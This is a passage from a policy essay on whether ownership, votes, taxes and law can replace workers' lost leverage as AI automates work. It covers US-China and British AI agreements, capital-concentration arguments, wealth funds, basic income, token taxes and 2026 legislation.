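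### What states have agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI while trying to stay ahead of each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they also planned to share methods for testing advanced models. But at the September meeting, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

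In November, Trump and President Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said competition would not affect this promise. In the same week, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither country has explained how the agreement will work.

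Some conditions for a lasting pact are present. Only two states are involved, and their leaders were due to meet in December for the fourth time in a year. A direct channel could also stop one side from mistaking an accident for a betrayal. But the two governments have announced no way to verify compliance, and Trump's reluctance suggests he thinks the lead is very valuable. The agreement covers only military decisions, so both governments remain free to replace their tax officials, judges and police with AI.

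Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". It would let people tell when AI was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work.

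Independent checks would address the weakness in the American and Chinese promise if both countries admitted the inspectors. The G20 has more members than the hypothetical pact could support, but most of them cannot build the most advanced AI, so it would matter less if they left. The proposal is still a call for an agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

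The principle that humans must retain control also doesn't specify which humans. Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future, but a dictator who commanded every AI system in his country would satisfy the principle. The payoffs in the game belong to the leaders who sign the pact, who could keep it for decades while ordinary people in both countries lost their leverage. If Davidson is right that leaders can protect their own power, citizens will still need some way to make those leaders share that power.

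## Whether ownership, votes and law can replace the leverage of work

People who could no longer withhold useful work might still make their leaders share power by owning part of the AI economy, voting out a government that neglected them, or going to court. The fourth premise is that these protections will not make up for the lost leverage in time.

### When saving stops raising wages

In December 2025, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI could concentrate wealth almost without limit. Thomas Piketty had claimed in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow unless something interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when saving by the rich also raised wages, but will be right once machines can replace workers.

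Suppose all the capital in a small economy is worth $1,000 and earns 10% a year, or $100. Its owners save until their capital is worth $2,000. If every machine needs a worker, the extra machines are not much use, and the return might fall to 4%. The owners then earn only $80, while employers bid up wages to compete for workers. If the machines can run themselves, the return might fall only to 9%. The owners then earn $180, and wages need not rise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that the American economy has behaved like the first case, where machines need workers.

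In the second case, differences in saving can compound for generations. Imagine two families that each start with $1 million, earn 10% a year and have no wages:

| | Saves 80% of its income | Saves 20% of its income |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending in the first year** | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| **Wealth after 50 years** | $46.9 million | $2.7 million |
| **Yearly spending after 50 years** | $938,000 | $215,000 |

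The thrifty family ends up 17 times as rich, and after about 25 years it also spends more. Large investors can buy into promising private companies, and if that raised the family's return to 12%, it would end up 36 times as rich.

Neither family is poor, however. People who start with nothing have the most to fear, since they would have no wages to save from. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Property, usually a home, makes up about half of what the poorer half of the population owns. Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would add much to the value of a cheap house, because it does not help anyone make computers, robots or energy.

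### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes both the prediction of extreme inequality and the proposed remedy.

He accepts that capital's share of income may rise, but doubts that it will reach 100%. Savers add machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and a reward for waiting. A chip might lose 30% of its value in a year, mostly because next year's chip is better. If savers also want 3% for waiting, they stop adding machines once new ones return less than 33% a year. Faster progress in AI makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return savers need. Capital's share might therefore settle at 70% or 80%, which would still leave workers with much less leverage than they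 have today.

Albrecht raises a more serious objection, that the tax can leave workers worse off even if they receive all the revenue. For example, an economy might produce 10 units a year, with half going to workers and half to owners of capital. Savers invest only if they earn 5% after tax. If the government takes half of capital income, they stop replacing machines until the remaining ones earn 10% before tax. In a standard model, output falls to 5, wages fall from 5 to 2.5, and the tax raises 1.25. Workers then have at most 3.75, down from 5. This would happen even if every country imposed the tax at the same rate, because savers could still avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it.

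If machines did all the work, the tax would slow growth, but people without capital would have no wages to lose and would gain from the revenue. Albrecht is therefore more convincing about the coming decades, and Trammell and Patel about the fully automated world they describe. A tax on land would avoid the problem in both periods, because it cannot reduce the supply of land. But only about 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources, so Trammell and Patel think such a tax would raise too little. A flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving either, but it would leave ownership as concentrated as before.

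Trammell and Patel admit that a single country would struggle to tax capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all new profits into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after eight or nine years. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. Robot factories could also move to places without skilled workers, where today's factories often cannot go.

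### Whether property would keep its meaning

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson doubts that AI could do everything and yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. He expects people's understanding of property to change as goods become abundant, and asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone's material wants were met. He may be right that property law would change, but those with the most power would have the most say in how it changed. The law could treat robots as common property, or it could stop protecting the small savings of people who had no way to object.

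In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Trammell and Patel also assume, without stating it, that people rather than AI systems will own most of the capital, that the law will protect fortunes of any size, and that governments will still be able to collect taxes. Mowshowitz is not much troubled by inequality itself, because a very small tax in such a rich world could make everyone comfortable. But he argues that if people without capital have no leverage, anything they receive is charity.

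In February 2026, Kulveit complained more generally that economists who model the world after AGI change a few numbers, such as how easily machines replace workers, but assume that institutions, such as state enforcement of property rights, stay as they are. Every model has to hold something fixed, and Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows from Piketty's assumptions. But Kulveit's point matters a great deal for the fourth premise, because if ownership depends on a state that responds to owners, small shareholders cannot rely on their shares to make the state respond to them.

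### Who owns the shares now

Ownership could not replace most people's wages today because most people own very little. In the first quarter of 2026, the poorest half of American households held 1.1% of the shares and mutual funds that households owned, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The Federal Reserve puts the share of the next 40% at 11.6%, down from 21.2% in 2002, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. If AI let companies pay American households an extra $1 trillion a year in proportion to these holdings, the money would go to them roughly as follows:

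| Households | Share of the money | Average per household |
|---|---|---|
| **Poorest half** | 1.1% | $170 |
| **Next 40%** | 11.6% | $2,200 |
| **Richest tenth** | 87.3% | $66,000 |

These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which ordinary employees are more likely to have. But wealth overall is also concentrated. CBS News reports that the richest 1% owned 31.7% of American wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. Their $55 trillion was about equal to the combined wealth of the poorest 90%. Rising share prices have probably contributed, since a record 33% of household wealth was in stocks at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

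Large investors also bought into the leading AI companies first. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon and Google had by then invested roughly $51 billion between them and had a paper gain of about $260 billion. Anyone with Amazon or Google shares gained indirectly, but few ordinary savers could have bought Anthropic's own shares while they were cheap.

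A large stake may not bring control. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no votes. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders was due to hold 50.1% of the votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon and Google still have considerable leverage, because Anthropic rents its chips from them and made about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A member of the public who buys ten shares gets a claim on the profits but not that leverage.

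Some of the new fortunes may eventually go to other people. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Each had about 240 million shares, so at the November price they had about $139 billion together, or roughly $400 for each American. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its holdings in OpenAI. The foundation has announced plans to give $25 billion, and it may not be able to sell its shares quickly. But the public cannot make the founders or the foundation give the money sooner.

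### Public wealth funds

A law could give people a claim that does not depend on a donor's goodwill. Several remedies aim to do this, or to keep work valuable for longer:

| Remedy | Incentive it changes | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Public wealth fund** | Voters gain a reason to defend the payments, and the state gains from AI companies' profits | A legislature, which must also find the money or the shares |
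| **Basic income** | Workers can afford to refuse bad jobs | A national legislature |
| **Tax on AI use** | Whoever pays the tax has a reason to use less AI | The legislature of each country where people use AI |
| **Tools that work with people** | Employers have a reason to keep hiring | Developers and investors, perhaps with subsidies |

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest a fund that owns part of highly automated companies and must pay citizens a fixed percentage. A fund that spends 4% of its value each year would need $135 trillion to pay about 270 million American adults $20,000 a year each. That is more than three-quarters of American households' current wealth. If AI made the country ten times richer, the same fund would equal only about 8% of household wealth. A fund could therefore realistically replace wages only after AI has created enormous wealth, though a government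 could start buying shares before then.

Alaska's voters have kept such payments but have not been able to protect their size. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor cut the dividend from the state's oil fund from about $2,050 a person to about $1,020, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 he abandoned his re-election campaign, and the winner had promised to restore full payments. But lawmakers wanted the money for public services, and the 2025 dividend was only $1,000. Most Alaskans also had jobs, so they had the leverage of work as well as their votes. Norway's much larger fund supports the national budget instead of paying citizens directly.

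Giving people their own shares would stop a governor from cutting the payments. In 1992, Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. As living standards collapsed, many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few businessmen gained control of much of the economy. Drago and Laine cite the rise of these oligarchs as a warning about sudden economic change. A government could ban people from selling their shares, but then they couldn't cash them in during an emergency.

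A public stake can also give the state the wrong incentive. In July 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that such a transfer was possible. In a company worth as much as Anthropic was in November, a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. A fund that spent 4% of this each year could pay everyone about $9. The government would own shares that lost value whenever it regulated the company strictly. Voters would need to check that it did not protect its investment at their expense.

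### Basic income as a strike fund

A basic income could give workers more leverage while employers still need them. With $1,000 a month from the state, the dairy technician whose savings ran out after two days might have held out until the dairy paid her bonus.

An experiment by Eva Vivalt and colleagues gives this some support. It compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with people who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced work by a little over an hour a week on average, and recipients became somewhat choosier about jobs. But the experiment was too small to affect what employers offered, so it does not show whether a national scheme would raise wages.

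The technician would lose this leverage if AI could run the machine. She could then stay at home for as long as she liked without costing the dairy anything, and only her vote and the courts would protect her income. A basic income therefore gives workers leverage only during the transition, and afterwards it needs some other leverage to protect it.

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would also cost about $3.2 trillion a year, compared with federal revenue of a little over $5 trillion in 2025. Congress would have to raise taxes or replace existing benefits. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of Americans supported such a payment and 54% opposed it. About two-thirds of people under 30 supported it, so support could grow even without mass unemployment.

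### Taxing the use of AI

*Position* proposes a token tax. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that sold $100 of AI use would pay the government $10. The cloud company that ran the model would check the token count. If it could not do so reliably, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and inspect the model's inner workings only as a last resort.

The tax would apply where people use AI rather than where companies build it, so countries with no leading AI company would also collect revenue. Companies could not avoid it by moving their data centres, but a firm might avoid it by running a free model on its own computers. *Position* treats that as an unsolved problem.

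The proposed tax would do little to protect jobs, however, because it exempts AI that businesses buy from other businesses. A firm that replaced a $50,000 employee with $10,000 of AI would pay nothing. Without the exemption, it would pay $1,000 and still save $39,000. The exemption makes sense for raising money, since taxing every stage of production discourages investment. But it means the tax would leave in place the incentive to automate too much, which the much larger automation tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model would correct.

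The tax also wouldn't raise much money yet. If people spent $100 billion a year on AI for their own use, a 10% tax would bring in $10 billion, or about 0.4% of what the American government collects in individual income tax. *Position* suggests waiting until AI produces very large profits or growth before applying the tax, but it also urges governments to pass the law early. Legislators could do both by passing the tax now and having it start automatically once AI companies' profits reached a set level.

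Even a willing legislature may face pressure from abroad. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax large digital companies, most of which are American. In June 2025 Canada cancelled such a tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. *Position* recommends that countries act together and points out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. A small country that depended on American AI would be much less able to resist American pressure.

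### Technology that keeps people useful

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine trust incentives more than laws. They write that AI will probably affect jobs before better institutions are in place, and that people can change what society rewards by choosing which technologies to build. They want developers to make tools that increase what a person can do, such as models that a small business can train on its own local knowledge. If employers got more from a person with AI than from AI alone, they would have a selfish reason to keep hiring.

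Drago and Laine also propose that governments and companies prevent disasters, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a disaster could persuade the public to give a few people control of all advanced AI. They propose that countries strengthen democracy by limiting the influence of money in campaigns and speeding up courts and legislatures. They would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. This ban would help with Mowshowitz's worry that AI systems could end up owning most capital, but a human owner could still let an AI make every decision.

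The plan's main advantage is that developers can build useful tools without waiting for a new law. Its weakness is that it relies on them preferring to build such tools, when they can charge a firm far more for a complete replacement for a $50,000 employee than for a tool that makes the employee 20% faster. Drago and Laine complained in 2025 that developers were putting too much effort into agents, and expected people working with AI to remain the best combination for at least a few years. Developers have kept building agents since. Trammell and Patel go further and call it hopeless to keep labour essential forever, because rising wages make it ever more profitable to replace people.

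Drago and Laine accept that their remedy is temporary. They value the extra years because more people could acquire skills, data and businesses of their own, and voters would have time to act. The plan should therefore be judged partly by what people do with that time.

### Whether votes need something behind them

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier after automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes as a reward for hard work, and people generally see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Voters would also gain more from taxing the rich as the rich came to own more.

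Recent American history gives little support for this. In 2001 a person could leave heirs $675,000 before the federal estate tax applied, and the top rate was 55%. By 2026 the threshold was $15 million and the rate 40%. Congress cut the tax while wealth became more concentrated, and the tax has long been unpopular even among people who will never pay it. They may think differently if they have no wages and no hope of becoming rich, but self-interest alone has not made them demand higher taxes on inheritance.

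It is harder to know whether elections would still decide anything. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep real power through their ability to destroy things rather than produce them, and note that AI may give more people this ability, for example by helping them make biological weapons. They hope society could arrange for people to have enough of this power to demand a say but too little to ruin the world. They compare this arrangement to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

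A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on the essay that biological weapons threaten people, not machines. A state that ran mostly on computers would be less vulnerable to them and would have a strong reason to watch or confine a population that could make them. This seems right. Strikes are useful because workers can stop and restart production without killing anyone, whereas carrying out a threat of mass death could not be undone. People would do better to protect elections, courts and human control of the police while they can still do so by ordinary means.

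### The window for action

According to the timing argument, people will become less able to obtain a remedy as their need for one grows. Suppose the demand for a remedy rises with the share of workers that AI has replaced, *x*, and people's power to obtain it falls with the share still working, 1 − *x*. The pressure on politicians is then the product, *x*(1 − *x*). If a remedy passes whenever this exceeds 0.16, it can pass only while AI has replaced between 20% and 80% of workers, because too few people want it before then and those who want it have too little power afterwards.

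The length of this window depends on how fast AI replaces workers. At another 5% of the original workforce each year, the window lasts 12 years, which includes three American presidential elections. At 30% a year, it lasts two years. Drago and Laine similarly warn that the curse would be much more severe if society both recognised the danger and automated within one election cycle.

The formula assumes that people who lose their jobs also lose their political power. If votes alone were enough, pressure would equal *x* and keep growing as more people needed help, so the window would never close. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly votes lose influence when voters no longer have jobs, which no country has yet tested.

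Visible harm can move politics quickly. In March 2020 the American president declared a national emergency over Covid-19, and within two weeks Congress had passed payments of $1,200 for most adults and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed. The government paid tens of millions of people who were not working and whose employers would have lost nothing if they had gone on strike. But these people could still vote, it was an election year, and everyone expected most of them to return to work.

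Some of this help did not last. Congress increased a tax credit for families with children in 2021 and let the increase expire after a year. Child poverty, on the measure that counts such benefits, then rose from 5.2% to 12.4%. Slow or local harm has also produced a weaker response than the pandemic did. The main federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, because Congress had not renewed it.

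If AI caused a sudden wave of layoffs across the country, voters would probably win help quickly, but they might find it harder to make that help permanent. If firms instead gradually stopped hiring young people, the losses might never produce a crisis that makes legislators act. So far, the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI looks more like the second case.

### What politicians have done by December 2026

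By 4 December 2026, members of the United States Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. These powers could correct some of the incentives to neglect safety. But the proposals mainly address dangerous models, so passing them would not settle who receives the income from AI.

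Voters appear to want more regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slow AI development. But people who hold this view may not change their vote over it, and companies may care about the issue much more than most voters do.

AI investors have begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and opposes what it considers excessive regulation. $100 million is less than 0.01% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz quotes the technology investor Paul Graham, who used to deny that technology billionaires turned their wealth into political power and now says that some do. But in February 2026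 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. At least while AI companies want different laws, voters have potential allies among them.

Congress has passed one measure that spreads ownership, though not because of AI. Under a 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that hold shares in American companies, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. Trammell and Patel also favour giving money to people who would otherwise inherit little. The law shows that even a Congress that cut taxes on large inheritances could agree to give every newborn some shares. But at a yearly return of 7%, the deposit would be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18, which would replace only a few weeks of an average American's pay.
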